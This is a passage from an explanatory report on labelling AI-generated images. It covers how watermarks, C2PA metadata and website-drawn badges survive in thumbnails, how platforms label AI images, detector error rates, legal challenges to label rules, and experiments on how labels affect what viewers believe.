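These results are excellent, but they are grouped into broad categories such as "spatial" and "quality", which don't show how far a picture can shrink before detection fails. The researchers also repeated the test on images at their original sizes, which averaged 469 by 387 pixels. SynthID-O still detected its mark in more than 97% of them at the harshest settings. These images are a little smaller than the size at which SynthID-O adds its mark, but much larger than a gallery thumbnail.

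Souček and colleagues tested Pixel Seal's 256-bit message on 1,000 AI-generated images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. Bit accuracy was 100% on untouched images, 95% after geometric changes such as cropping, and 91% after a combined test that changed the brightness, cropped the image to half its area and heavily compressed it as a JPEG (quality 40). At 91%, an accidental match is practically impossible. But the cropped image is still about 900 pixels on each side, so the test is better evidence about cropping and compression than about thumbnails.

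In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues independently tested Pixel Seal on 500 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. To imitate sharing on social media, they shrank each image to 75% of its width and height, saved it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarged it again. They counted a mark as detected if the decoder read at least 75% of the bits correctly, a level that an unmarked image should reach less than once in a trillion tries. Their checks classified every image correctly, but the smallest copy was 768 pixels wide, so the test covered only mild rescaling.

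*ONRW* (2026) went further, shrinking images to 70% and 30% of their original size. Its average bit accuracy across common edits was above 95%. Shrinking to 30% discards 91% of the pixels, but an image 1,024 pixels wide would still be 307 pixels wide. It would have to shrink to about 12% to reach a width of 120 pixels.

*MetaSeal* (2025) handled downscaling less well. It embeds a cryptographic signature, which lets software check who made the mark but tolerates few reading errors. Verification succeeded every time when images stayed the same size or grew to as much as double, but became less reliable when they shrank. The success rate also fell with cropping, from 97% after a 5% crop to 83% after a 25% crop.

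Image handling can also damage one part of a watermark and leave another readable. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (Li, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that helps a publisher tell which release of a picture someone has and when the publisher last approved each part of it. Some of the ordinary handling tested in the paper made it harder for software to recognise the release but left the labels for parts of the picture readable.

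| Test | Resizing | Compression or cropping in the same test | Result | Thumbnail size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Gowal and colleagues) | No separate result for resizing | Yes, in some combinations | 99.98% detected at 0.1% false positives | Not shown |
| Pixel Seal (Souček and colleagues) | No separate result for resizing | Both | 91% of bits correct in the combined test | Not shown |
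| Pixel Seal (Nemecek and colleagues) | 1,024 to 768 pixels, then enlarged | Compression | All detected | No, mild rescaling |
| *ONRW* | To 70% and 30% | No | Over 95% of bits correct on average across edits | Only if the original was small |

Compression may damage watermarks in thumbnails more than these tests suggest. Abud and colleagues compared 24 watermarking methods on sets of original images ranging from 299 by 299 to 2,040 by 1,300 pixels. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, average detection after a range of alterations was 59% for the smallest images and 72.5% for the largest. After JPEG compression at quality 50, decoders misread 20% of the watermark bits in the smallest images and 7% in the largest.

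This is because decoders typically shrink pictures to between 224 and 512 pixels before reading them, which averages away much of the compression damage in a large picture. A website normally compresses a thumbnail after shrinking it, so no later averaging repairs the damage. The researchers marked the small pictures in this comparison at their small size, so the figures don't directly measure what happens to thumbnails of large marked pictures. But they suggest that a test at one size is a poor guide to another. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), for example, measured everything at 256 by 256 pixels and cautions against applying its numbers to other sizes without adjustment.

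On this evidence, a good current system could probably detect its own mark in a 250-pixel copy of a large picture, if the website hadn't cropped or compressed it heavily. Detection is uncertain at 120 pixels and seems unlikely at 60. Reading a message of 100 bits or more would fail at larger sizes than detection would. These are estimates from the arithmetic and the design of the systems, since none of the results above is for a 120- or 60-pixel copy.

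### Visibility, message length and robustness

A designer who wants a mark to survive in smaller thumbnails can make it stronger, coarser or shorter. Each has a cost.

In the earlier example, the fine mark would need to be eight times stronger to score 5 in the 128-pixel thumbnail. That would mean changing every pixel by eight brightness levels, which would leave visible grain in a smooth sky. Souček and colleagues measured a milder trade-off between visibility and accuracy by training Pixel Seal with different settings. In the combined test, 96% of the bits were read correctly with the most visible version and 86% with the least visible. The two versions scored 0.56 and 0.30 on a visibility scale where 75% of people would notice a difference of 1.

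More of a watermark survives the averaging in downscaling if its pattern is coarser, but people notice broad blotches on plain areas more easily than fine grain hidden in grass or hair. In *MetaSeal*, training without simulated damage put the mark in the finest details, where it was harder to see but fragile. Adding simulated damage to the training shifted the mark to medium-sized details, which made it sturdier and slightly more visible.

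Shortening the message gives each bit more pixels. In the thumbnail with a total score of 5, cutting the message from 256 bits to 32 would raise bit accuracy from 62% to 81%. A 32-bit message can still distinguish about four billion users or images, though it leaves less room for error correction. But longer messages can make yes-or-no detection more reliable, because software can accept more wrong bits and still rule out a coincidental match. Abud and colleagues found that this helped only up to a point, as a system with a 1,024-bit message was no more robust than similar ones with 256 bits.

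StegaStamp, an older system whose design favours robustness, can leave visible flaws in a picture. Abud and colleagues rated it the most robust of the methods that mark finished pictures. But when Gowal and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures, StegaStamp caused the largest increase in reported flaws of any system they compared, and SynthID-O caused the smallest.

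Whether a watermark survives also depends on the picture. Logos, pixel art and other images with large plain areas have few places to hide a watermark, so a provider has to accept a weaker mark or a more visible one. Gowal and colleagues say that a provider may reasonably leave some nearly uniform images unmarked. A thumbnail of an unmarked image would have no watermark to detect, even though AI made the image.

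No current watermark is proof against somebody who deliberately sets out to remove it.

### AI upscaling of a marked thumbnail

Enlarging the 128-pixel harbour thumbnail to 1,024 pixels with an AI upscaler brings the image back to a million pixels, but the score stays below 40. The upscaler doesn't have the secret key, so the pixels it adds provide no new evidence of the original mark.

A faithful upscaler might leave a coarse mark roughly as detectable as it was in the thumbnail, because many decoders shrink the picture again before reading it, which would average away most of the added detail. A generative upscaler is riskier because it may smooth out the faint pattern as noise or redraw the areas that contained it. Abud and colleagues tested image restoration models, including the widely used upscaler Real-ESRGAN, and found that they erased some of the watermark signal but did less damage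 than the most destructive alterations. If a mark was barely detectable in the thumbnail, even a small further loss might make it undetectable.

The upscaling service may also add its own watermark, which can interfere with the first. If the thumbnail came from a real photograph, the new watermark correctly shows that an AI system processed the image. But software that reports only "AI watermark found" could lead people to think AI invented the whole scene.

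Even if the harbour picture's watermark survives in the 250-pixel copy on Wikipedia and software can identify that copy as AI-generated, a person reading the article still sees a Roman harbour with no label.

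## Labels in metadata and labels drawn by websites

A website can draw a label on an unmarked thumbnail if the uploader, an invisible watermark or the file's metadata indicates that a model made or altered the picture. Metadata can hold the most detail, but it is the easiest to lose when a site makes a smaller copy.

### How a signed record is tied to its file

Suppose the model that made the Roman harbour picture also attached a Content Credential, the signed record described earlier. The record has three main parts in version 2.2 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. Assertions are individual statements, for example that a generative model created the image. A claim lists the assertions, and a digital signature covers the claim.

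One assertion must contain a hash of the image file, which is a short code that software calculates from the file's data. Changing even one bit of that data produces a completely different code. The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the record. To check the harbour picture, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If the two match and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the picture since it was signed. C2PA calls this link between the record and the picture a hard binding.

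The hard binding breaks when a site makes a thumbnail, because the 250-pixel copy is a new file with different bytes and therefore a different hash. Nemecek and colleagues point out that even recompressing a picture at its original size breaks the match. A checker then reports a mismatch if the thumbnail program copied the old record unchanged, or finds no record if the program left it out.

The metadata field maintained by the IPTC holds an unsigned code, such as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for the output of a generative model, and a program can copy it into a thumbnail of any size. But anyone can change or delete the code without leaving a trace.

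### Signing the thumbnail again

The C2PA specification has a procedure for resized copies. The program that makes the thumbnail treats the original picture as an "ingredient", copies the picture's record into the new file, and adds a second record with a hash of the thumbnail. The second record's signature covers the thumbnail, and the old record remains readable.

Cloudflare, which delivers images for other websites, has offered to preserve Content Credentials in resized images since February 2025. In *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images*, Allen gives the example of a Nikon photograph that Cloudflare shrinks from 8,256 by 5,504 pixels to 800 by 533. The camera's record and Nikon's signature stay unchanged, and Cloudflare adds a signed entry marked "resized" with both sets of dimensions. Allen also shrank a picture from OpenAI's DALL-E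 to a width of 1,000 pixels, and a public checking tool could still show its full history.

The site owner has to switch this on, according to Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials*. It has no effect on a picture that arrives without a record.

Signed records can also make thumbnails much larger. For formats such as JPEG, the C2PA specification recommends initially reserving 25 kilobytes for the signature, while a gallery thumbnail may take up only about 5 kilobytes. This supports the Wikimedia developer's argument for stripping metadata to keep thumbnails small, at least for signed records. C2PA suggests compressing the record when it is large and the image is small, and a site can also keep the record outside the image file.

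### Recovering a lost record

If a site has removed the record from an image, software may be able to find another copy. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the format, calls a record that can be recovered this way a durable Content Credential. According to the group's *Durable Content Credentials*, the creator's software stores the record online as well as in the file, hides an identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark, and calculates a fingerprint, a compact description of what the picture looks like. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint hardly changes when the picture changes slightly. If the metadata is missing, software can use the watermark or the fingerprint to look up the stored record.

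Both methods are less reliable for thumbnails. The software has to read the watermark's identifier, which, as the previous section explained, requires a larger image than just detecting the watermark does. A fingerprint needs no hidden signal, so it might work on smaller copies, but it finds only likely matches.

Fingerprint matching is a particular problem for AI-upscaled images. A faithful upscale and its original look almost identical as thumbnails, so their fingerprints could be almost the same. A search might return the camera's record for the upscaled image, or the upscaler's record for the original. Sites that rely on fingerprints should treat these matches as possible rather than certain.

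### How often platforms add a label

Social networks don't need to keep an image's metadata if they read it at upload and add their own label. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* and found nine that said they looked for signals such as metadata marks and Content Credentials.

Platforms often fail to label AI-generated images and videos. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

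Part of the explanation is that the platforms looked for different kinds of metadata. According to IPTC, Instagram seemed to read the plain IPTC field but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both, but recognised only OpenAI's C2PA records and not Google's more complex ones. IPTC recommends that AI tools write both kinds. This would help on platforms that read only one kind, and Pinterest could then recognise Google's images from the plain field.

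In the newest audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools on 21 September 2026 and checked the posts a day later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), including 16 of the 27 still images.

| Platform | Still images labelled | Videos labelled | Where labels appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | Some directly visible, others only in the post's description |
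| TikTok | 4 of 9 | 6 of 8 | All directly visible |
| X | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 | All directly visible |
| YouTube | Not tested | 5 of 8 | Some directly visible, others only in the post's description |

Instagram seems to have improved a lot since March, although the two audits used different tools and the later one had only one image from each. The researchers could detect signals in 15 of the 17 files with free tools, so missing metadata doesn't explain most of the failures. TikTok, for example, didn't label an OpenAI image that had ordinary metadata, a C2PA record and a watermark. Instagram did label an image from the company Luma in which the researchers found only a visible watermark, so it must sometimes use evidence other than metadata.

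These files came straight from the AI tools, whereas pictures that people share have often passed through other sites and lost their metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, storms and politicians, and identified 43 deep fakes in a sample of 400 posts. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label.

Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported in November that X was testing a new automated way to detect and tag AI posts. On 2 December, Meta said realistic AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook must carry a label, and that it would limit the reach of those that don't. In August, Instagram's labelling rule for creators had covered only video and audio. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, notes it is unclear how well Meta will enforce the change.

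### On the post or behind a click

Even when Instagram and YouTube label a post as AI-generated, the label sometimes appears only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. In a collection of 10,722 posts from late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, as were all of those on TikTok and X.

"Directly visible" here means the label appears on the post itself. Profile pages and search results usually show a grid of small cover images, and the audit's figures don't show whether the label also appears on those. If it doesn't, someone who scans the grid without opening a post gets no warning, even if the platform labels every post.

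### A badge that doesn't shrink

A website can label thumbnails as well as full-size images by storing one fact about each file, such as "AI-generated: yes". Whenever a page displays the picture, at any size, the site's code looks up that fact and places a badge on top. The browser draws the badge as text after the server has shrunk, cropped and compressed the picture, so those steps can't damage the badge.

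The letters can therefore be the same size everywhere. In ordinary caption type, the capitals in "AI" are about 9 pixels tall and fit on an 18-by-15-pixel panel. That panel covers under 1% of a 250-by-167 thumbnail, about 3% of a 120-by-80 one and 11% of a 60-by-40 one. The panel is fairly large in the smallest thumbnail, but people can still read the letters, whereas letters printed into the original at China's 5% minimum would be only 2 pixels tall there.

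A badge drawn by the website is also easier to correct. If someone later discovers that a picture is AI-generated, the site updates its record for the picture, and the badge appears on every thumbnail the next time a page loads. A label inside the image would require uploading a new version and making new copies at every size.

Two small plugins for WordPress, the website-building software, show how this works. Neither had any user reviews on its WordPress page, so they are examples rather than recommendations. *One Step AI Image Marker* adds a checkbox to each picture in a site's media library. Ticking it puts "AI-generated" in the picture's lower right corner. On small images, the badge shrinks to a short label with a tooltip, which normally appears when someone points a mouse at the label and so is less useful on a phone. The plugin also writes the IPTC code into the original and every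 smaller copy. According to its documentation, Google can read that code and show an AI notice in image search.

*AIM Transparency* offers separate badges for "AI Generated" and "AI Modified". The "AI Modified" badge would suit an AI-upscaled photograph. It translates its badges into 22 languages, which solves the problem of the website builder who complained about exporting each picture once per language.

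A badge that a website draws over an image can fail in ways that one printed into the image can't. *One Step AI Image Marker* can't put its badge on a page's background images. The developers of *AIM Transparency* had to fix a fault in online shops. When a shopper chose a different version of a product, the picture changed but the badge didn't, so a real photograph could be labelled "AI Generated" and an AI image could have no badge.

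### What Wikimedia Commons records

Wikimedia Commons already stores facts that a badge could use, but in several places. Declaring on the upload form that AI made an image adds a template called PD-algorithm to the file page. "PD" stands for public domain, so the template is mainly a statement about copyright. Upscaled files have their own template and categories, described earlier. Commons also has structured data, which are short statements in a fixed format that software can read, and these can identify a file as an "AI-generated image".

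When this information stays on the file page, people can add AI-generated images to articles where such images are discouraged. Wikipedia's mobile app suggests pictures from Commons to people who want to illustrate an article. According to the 2026 bug report *Image Suggestions uses AI-generated images from Commons* on Wikimedia Phabricator, a user accepted an AI-generated picture for English Wikipedia, assuming it was appropriate because other language editions used it. English Wikipedia generally discourages such images.

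The reporter asked for the app to filter them out. A developer replied that this was "not easy". The template is part of the file page's text, so the software would have to search that text for it. Many AI images have no template because their uploaders never declared them. The filter would also have to follow English Wikipedia's rules even when the suggestion came from an edition that allowed the picture. Another participant noted that the picture did have the structured statement, added by hand, and asked whether the suggestion software could use it. The task was still open on 31 May 2026.

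A badge on the suggested picture would have avoided part of this difficulty, because the editor could see that the picture was AI-generated and decide whether to use it, without the app needing to know each edition's rules. Structured data seems a better basis for the badge than the PD-algorithm tag, which is unsuitable for an AI-upscaled photograph that may still be in copyright. But neither a badge nor a filter would work for pictures that nobody had declared as AI-generated or AI-upscaled.

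Content Credentials could fill some of those gaps. A separate request on Wikimedia Phabricator is for Commons to display C2PA records beside its images. Its example is somebody who finds a hundred pictures of a city and wants an actual photograph. Commons could read each record at upload, while the original file is intact, and save the result as structured data. Thumbnails then wouldn't need to carry a record, which would avoid the problems of broken hashes and large files.

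Commons would still have to avoid treating a missing record as evidence that a picture is a real photograph, because screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### When the picture leaves the site

EU rules accept a badge that a website draws over an image, but the badge is usually lost when somebody saves the thumbnail or another site displays the file. A screenshot captures the badge, though anyone can crop it out afterwards. A screenshot may miss a caption beside the picture, and it never keeps the original metadata.

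When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, both as ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record. The next site can then read the label and draw its own badge, but only if it looks for the label. TikTok's approach seems the best available, since it gives people a label they can see and gives other websites one that software can read.

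### When metadata and a watermark disagree

A site that checks both the metadata and the watermark may get conflicting answers. Nemecek and colleagues studied pictures that had a valid C2PA record describing only human editing, but whose pixels contained a detectable watermark from an AI system.

This is possible because a valid signature doesn't show that the record's statements are true. C2PA says that Content Credentials don't indicate whether content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) similarly distinguishes a file's history from whether its content truthfully represents real events.

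The researchers submitted one AI-generated picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking tool, with two different metadata records. The tool reported that the picture was AI-generated with one record and human-edited with the other. It didn't look for the watermark. A check that compared the record with the watermark classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 in which the two contradicted each other.

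The watermark remained easy to detect in these large images. In a small thumbnail, it may be too weak to detect. The combined check would then have only the misleading record and would find nothing wrong. A website should therefore run the check on the original upload and use the result for every thumbnail.

An AI-upscaled photograph can have both a camera's record and the upscaler's watermark, and both can be correct even though they seem to contradict each other. The right badge for such a picture is "AI-upscaled", not "AI-generated". A more detailed record could help by marking the regions that AI modified, which might be only the face. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how to do this.

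If the site can't tell which explanation is right, a cautious badge such as "AI may have been used" would be fairer than a definite one. Uploaders also need a way to challenge mistaken labels. Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when human-made work was labeled as AI, though Meta now says creators can request a review.

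## Whether a thumbnail-legible label can be enforced

A website can draw a readable badge on a thumbnail once it knows that AI made or altered the picture. A legal duty would also have to reach pictures that nobody has declared, including those whose makers would rather not declare them. The case for requiring a readable label in every thumbnail rests on five premises:

1. The law can identify somebody who has to label the picture.
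2. Somebody can find the pictures whose labels are missing.
3. Copies of the picture keep the label.
4. A label of the necessary size is lawful, and people will tolerate it.
5. Labels help viewers even when many AI images don't have one.

All five hold fairly well when a company publishes a picture on its own website, but much less well when strangers copy a picture from site to site.

### Who has to add the label

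For businesses, it is usually clear under EU law who the deployer is. The European Commission's guidelines count freelance work, and anything that regularly earns a person money, as professional activity. A self-employed designer who makes deep fakes for clients is therefore a deployer. When an employee makes one on instructions, the employer is the deployer. If the holiday company orders its festival picture from an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, the duty falls on the agency.

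Private users have no such duty, even if they spread a deep fake on social media. If a resident of the seaside town makes the same festival picture for fun, it needs only the machine-readable mark from the image generator's provider.

Even that mark may be missing if the resident uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. Free and open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50, but the guidelines exempt a developer who releases only a model or another component that isn't a complete system. The Commission only encourages these developers to build in marking. So when a private user runs such a model and posts the result, perhaps nobody has a duty under Article 50 to mark or label it. If a company builds the same model into an app under its own name, the company becomes a provider and has to mark the output.

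The EU's labelling rules can apply to foreign companies, but they are harder to enforce abroad. A deployer outside the EU has to label a deep fake if it foresees that people in the EU will see it, and the guidelines say this includes posting it on the globally accessible internet. A foreign provider is also covered if people use its system's output in the EU, unless that use was incidental or unforeseeable. A regulator may still struggle to collect a fine from a small company with no staff or money in Europe. Hosts, which aren't deployers, may have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

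Deep fakes made before 2 August 2026 are exempt, so an inspector who finds an unlabelled picture has to establish when it was made, as well as who made it and whether they were acting professionally. The inspector can't tell any of this from the pixels, and a copy has often lost the metadata that might help.

China's rules leave fewer gaps because platforms have duties too, and a regulator can at least always identify the platform.

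### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose a site receives a million uploads, 5% of them AI-made, and runs a classifier, a program that estimates from the picture itself whether AI made it. The classifier catches 90% of the AI images and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 45,000 AI images and 19,000 real ones, so about 30% of its 64,000 flags are wrong, and it misses 5,000 AI images.

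In general, if p is the share of uploads that are AI-made, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of real images that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − p)f ÷ [pr + (1 − p)f]

The result depends heavily on p, the share of uploads that are AI-made. If p is only 1%, the same classifier correctly flags 9,000 AI images and wrongly flags 19,800 real ones, so 69% of its flags are wrong. A library of historical photographs could therefore have far more trouble with false flags than an art-sharing site that uses the same software.

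Current classifiers do worse than this example on difficult images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The ten purpose-built visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best balance, catching 60% and wrongly flagging 1.6%.

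The table applies these rates to the million uploads.

| Detector | AI images found | AI images missed | Real images accused | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 45,000 | 5,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30,000 | 20,000 | 14,900 | 33% |
| PE-518, a visual detector | 11,400 | 38,600 | 16,300 | 59% |
| Average of the ten visual detectors | 13,800 | 36,200 | 110,200 | 89% |

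Detectors might do better on ordinary uploads, which would probably include many easier images. But their scores on easier tests can be misleading. PE-518 averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks but scored 61% on the new collection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of real photographs accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 20 pairs of photographs, each an original and a slightly edited version. In 17 of the pairs, most detectors accepted both pictures as real. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and submitted the result as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. No detector both flagged that edited version and accepted the original.

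Even a perfect classifier would find only AI images. It couldn't tell whether a particular image legally needed a label.

### Small and upscaled images

Shrinking an image weakens the fine traces that many detectors rely on, but the effect varies greatly between detectors. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on half-size images and found balanced accuracies from 63% to 93%, with the best two above 92%. In *Look Closer* (2026), the detector's score fell from 93% to 87% at half resolution, and to 81% after JPEG compression.

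A half-size picture can still be several hundred pixels wide, much larger than a gallery thumbnail. The evidence at around thumbnail size comes from narrower sets of images. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) shrank paintings to 112 by 112 pixels, then enlarged them again for CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers. The AI-generated and human paintings remained largely separate. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) tested medical scans at 32, 64 and 128 pixels, and every detector was very accurate at the largest size. So detectors can work at 128 pixels when all the images are of one kind. A site that receives every kind of picture can't assume the same accuracy, and should run its classifier on the original upload.

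AI-upscaled images are harder to classify in principle because they mix recorded content with invented detail. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports scores of 85% and 89% for its detector on material that included AI-upscaled images instead of fully generated ones. That would be useful for screening, but a site can't use a classifier that outputs only "real" or "AI" to decide whether to label an image "AI-upscaled" or "AI-generated".

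Upscaling can also hide other edits. *TGIF2* (2026) found that upscaling edited pictures with Real-ESRGAN markedly weakened tools that locate the altered part of an image. If someone removes a passer-by and then upscales the whole photograph, these tools may have more trouble finding where the passer-by was.

### Checking by eye and by source

Most people can't reliably recognise a good AI image by looking at it, so a site couldn't rely on them to review the flags. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on sorting real photographs from Midjourney images chosen to be difficult. They were right 54% of the time, and repeated attempts helped little. They spent about seven seconds on each picture, so a careful volunteer might do better, but probably not by enough to settle a dispute.

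Evidence about where a picture came from is more useful. When Yu and colleagues built their collection, human reviewers accepted an image as AI-made only if they had evidence such as the creator's own disclosure, the original photograph, a visible generation mark or a published investigation. A website could use the same standard, but at five minutes each, reviewing the 64,000 flags in the worked example would take more than 5,300 hours.

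Checking for invisible watermarks first would reduce the work. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the setting Google used to test SynthID-O, a detector would wrongly flag only 950 of the 950,000 real images. It would miss every AI image without that particular watermark, including most of those from people who deliberately avoid systems that add one. The second premise is therefore fairly sound for images from cooperating providers. For other images, a classifier can help moderators choose which to review, but its result alone is too unreliable to justify a penalty.

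### When a copy loses the label

Every kind of mark can disappear from a copy, and often nobody is legally responsible for the loss. China's ban on malicious removal wouldn't easily cover an automatic crop, and the EU's AI Act doesn't penalise a host that crops off the festival picture's label.

Losing a label also makes it harder for software to recognise a picture as AI-generated. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 AI images to remove surrounding material, such as the rest of a social media post, the eight general-purpose models caught 13 percentage points fewer of them on average. On the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text describing the claim, detection fell by 45 points. One model rejected a train picture because it had a watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage.

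Many thumbnails lose labels placed in a post's text or near the edge of the image, because picture grids usually leave out the text and crop the edges. A rule that relies on every copy keeping its label would often fail, in many cases without anyone breaking the law. Requiring a site to label its own thumbnails is more realistic, because the site makes those copies and can draw a new badge on each.

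### A label that would fill the screen

A US court has already blocked a law with a demanding rule on label size. California's AB 2839 covered election-related pictures, video and audio that would falsely appear authentic, and let anyone who received them sue for damages. Satirists could publish such content if they added a disclaimer saying it had been manipulated. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), the disclaimer had to be as large as the largest text in the advertisement.

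Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies as "Mr Reagan", challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). In October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked its enforcement, finding that California had not used the least restrictive means of protecting elections. The Babylon Bee, a satire site, later joined the case, and on 29 August 2025 the judge made the block permanent.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections. But it found that California's law treated speech differently according to its subject, its viewpoint and who was speaking. For example, the law covered deceptive content that could harm a candidate but not content that could help one. The court also found the law unconstitutionally vague. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed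 Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) refers to the objection to compulsory labels on satire.

The court reasoned that in many cases the disclaimer would be large enough to take up the entire screen, which would effectively ban the video, according to the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection in *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025).

For example, suppose an advertisement has a picture 1,200 pixels wide and 800 tall, with a headline in capitals 120 pixels tall. The sentence "This image has been digitally manipulated", in Arial at the headline's size, needs three lines and takes up about three quarters of the picture's height. The compact "AI" panel suggested earlier for thumbnails covers about 2% of the picture. Much of the problem therefore came from setting a whole sentence in large type.

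A short label would avoid that objection but not all the others. It would still force people to put words on their own political speech, and the court's criticisms of the law's viewpoint bias and vagueness didn't depend on the label's size. A law that required "AI" on every realistic AI image, whatever its message, would have a better chance of being upheld. A law limited to advertising might too, because American courts give commercial speech less protection.

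The "least restrictive means" test could also favour labels that websites draw over images. Such a badge can stay readable in a gallery thumbnail while covering about 3% of it, and it leaves the creator's file unchanged. A state that required a much larger label in the image itself would have to explain why the badge wasn't enough.

But American law also limits what a state can demand of websites. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* describes a companion law, AB 2655, which required platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content as inauthentic, fake or false. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck that law down too. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

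California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The state filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026 and the challengers replied on 11 March, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by HLLI, the law institute that represents Kohls. The appeal was still pending at that point.

These rulings concern what a government can require, and the First Amendment doesn't stop a private website from making labelling a condition of uploading. The EU's lighter disclosure rule for evident satire addresses part of the objection that succeeded in California. On current evidence, the fourth premise is plausible for a small "AI" badge but doubtful for any long or very large label.

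### What labels do to belief

In labelling experiments, labels consistently reduce people's belief in AI-generated images, but only modestly. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts and asked whether the events in them had happened. Half the posts contained AI images, and the two groups shown labels saw them on three of those six images. An "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A "Misleading" label had almost the same effect. They compare the "AI-generated" result with an earlier American study by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which the same label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations.

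A label describes how an image was made, but viewers may take it as a judgment on the whole post. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each person judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Participants judged false claims with AI images correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

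The labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, participants became very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. One group still relied on the labels even though a third of the posts they saw were labelled wrongly. If a site acted on every flag in the worked example, many viewers might believe the 19,000 false accusations.

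The main objection to partial labelling is that people may take a missing label as a guarantee of authenticity. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that seeing labels on some images slightly raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect. When they analysed unlabelled AI images separately, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also lowered belief in posts, even when the posts' claims were true.

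A rough calculation suggests when partial labelling does more good than harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091 in the German experiment, and exposure to labels raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019. If a share c of AI images has labels, the two effects cancel out when

0.091c = 0.019(1 − c)

which gives c ≈ 17%. Above that level, labels would reduce overall belief in AI images. The September 2026 platform audit described earlier found labels on 14 of 43 deep fakes, or 33%, which is comfortably above the threshold.

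But the calculation assumes that every image is equally harmful and that the indirect effect stays the same as labelling becomes more common. People who want to deceive are the least likely to declare that they used AI, so unlabelled images may cause most of the harm. If a third of AI images have labels but nearly all of those are harmless illustrations, viewers could trust the harmful images that have no label slightly more.

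Making labels larger might not solve this. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, in earlier experiments with fact-checking warnings on headlines, larger, more noticeable warnings strengthened both the intended effect and the unwanted one, which remained about a third as large.

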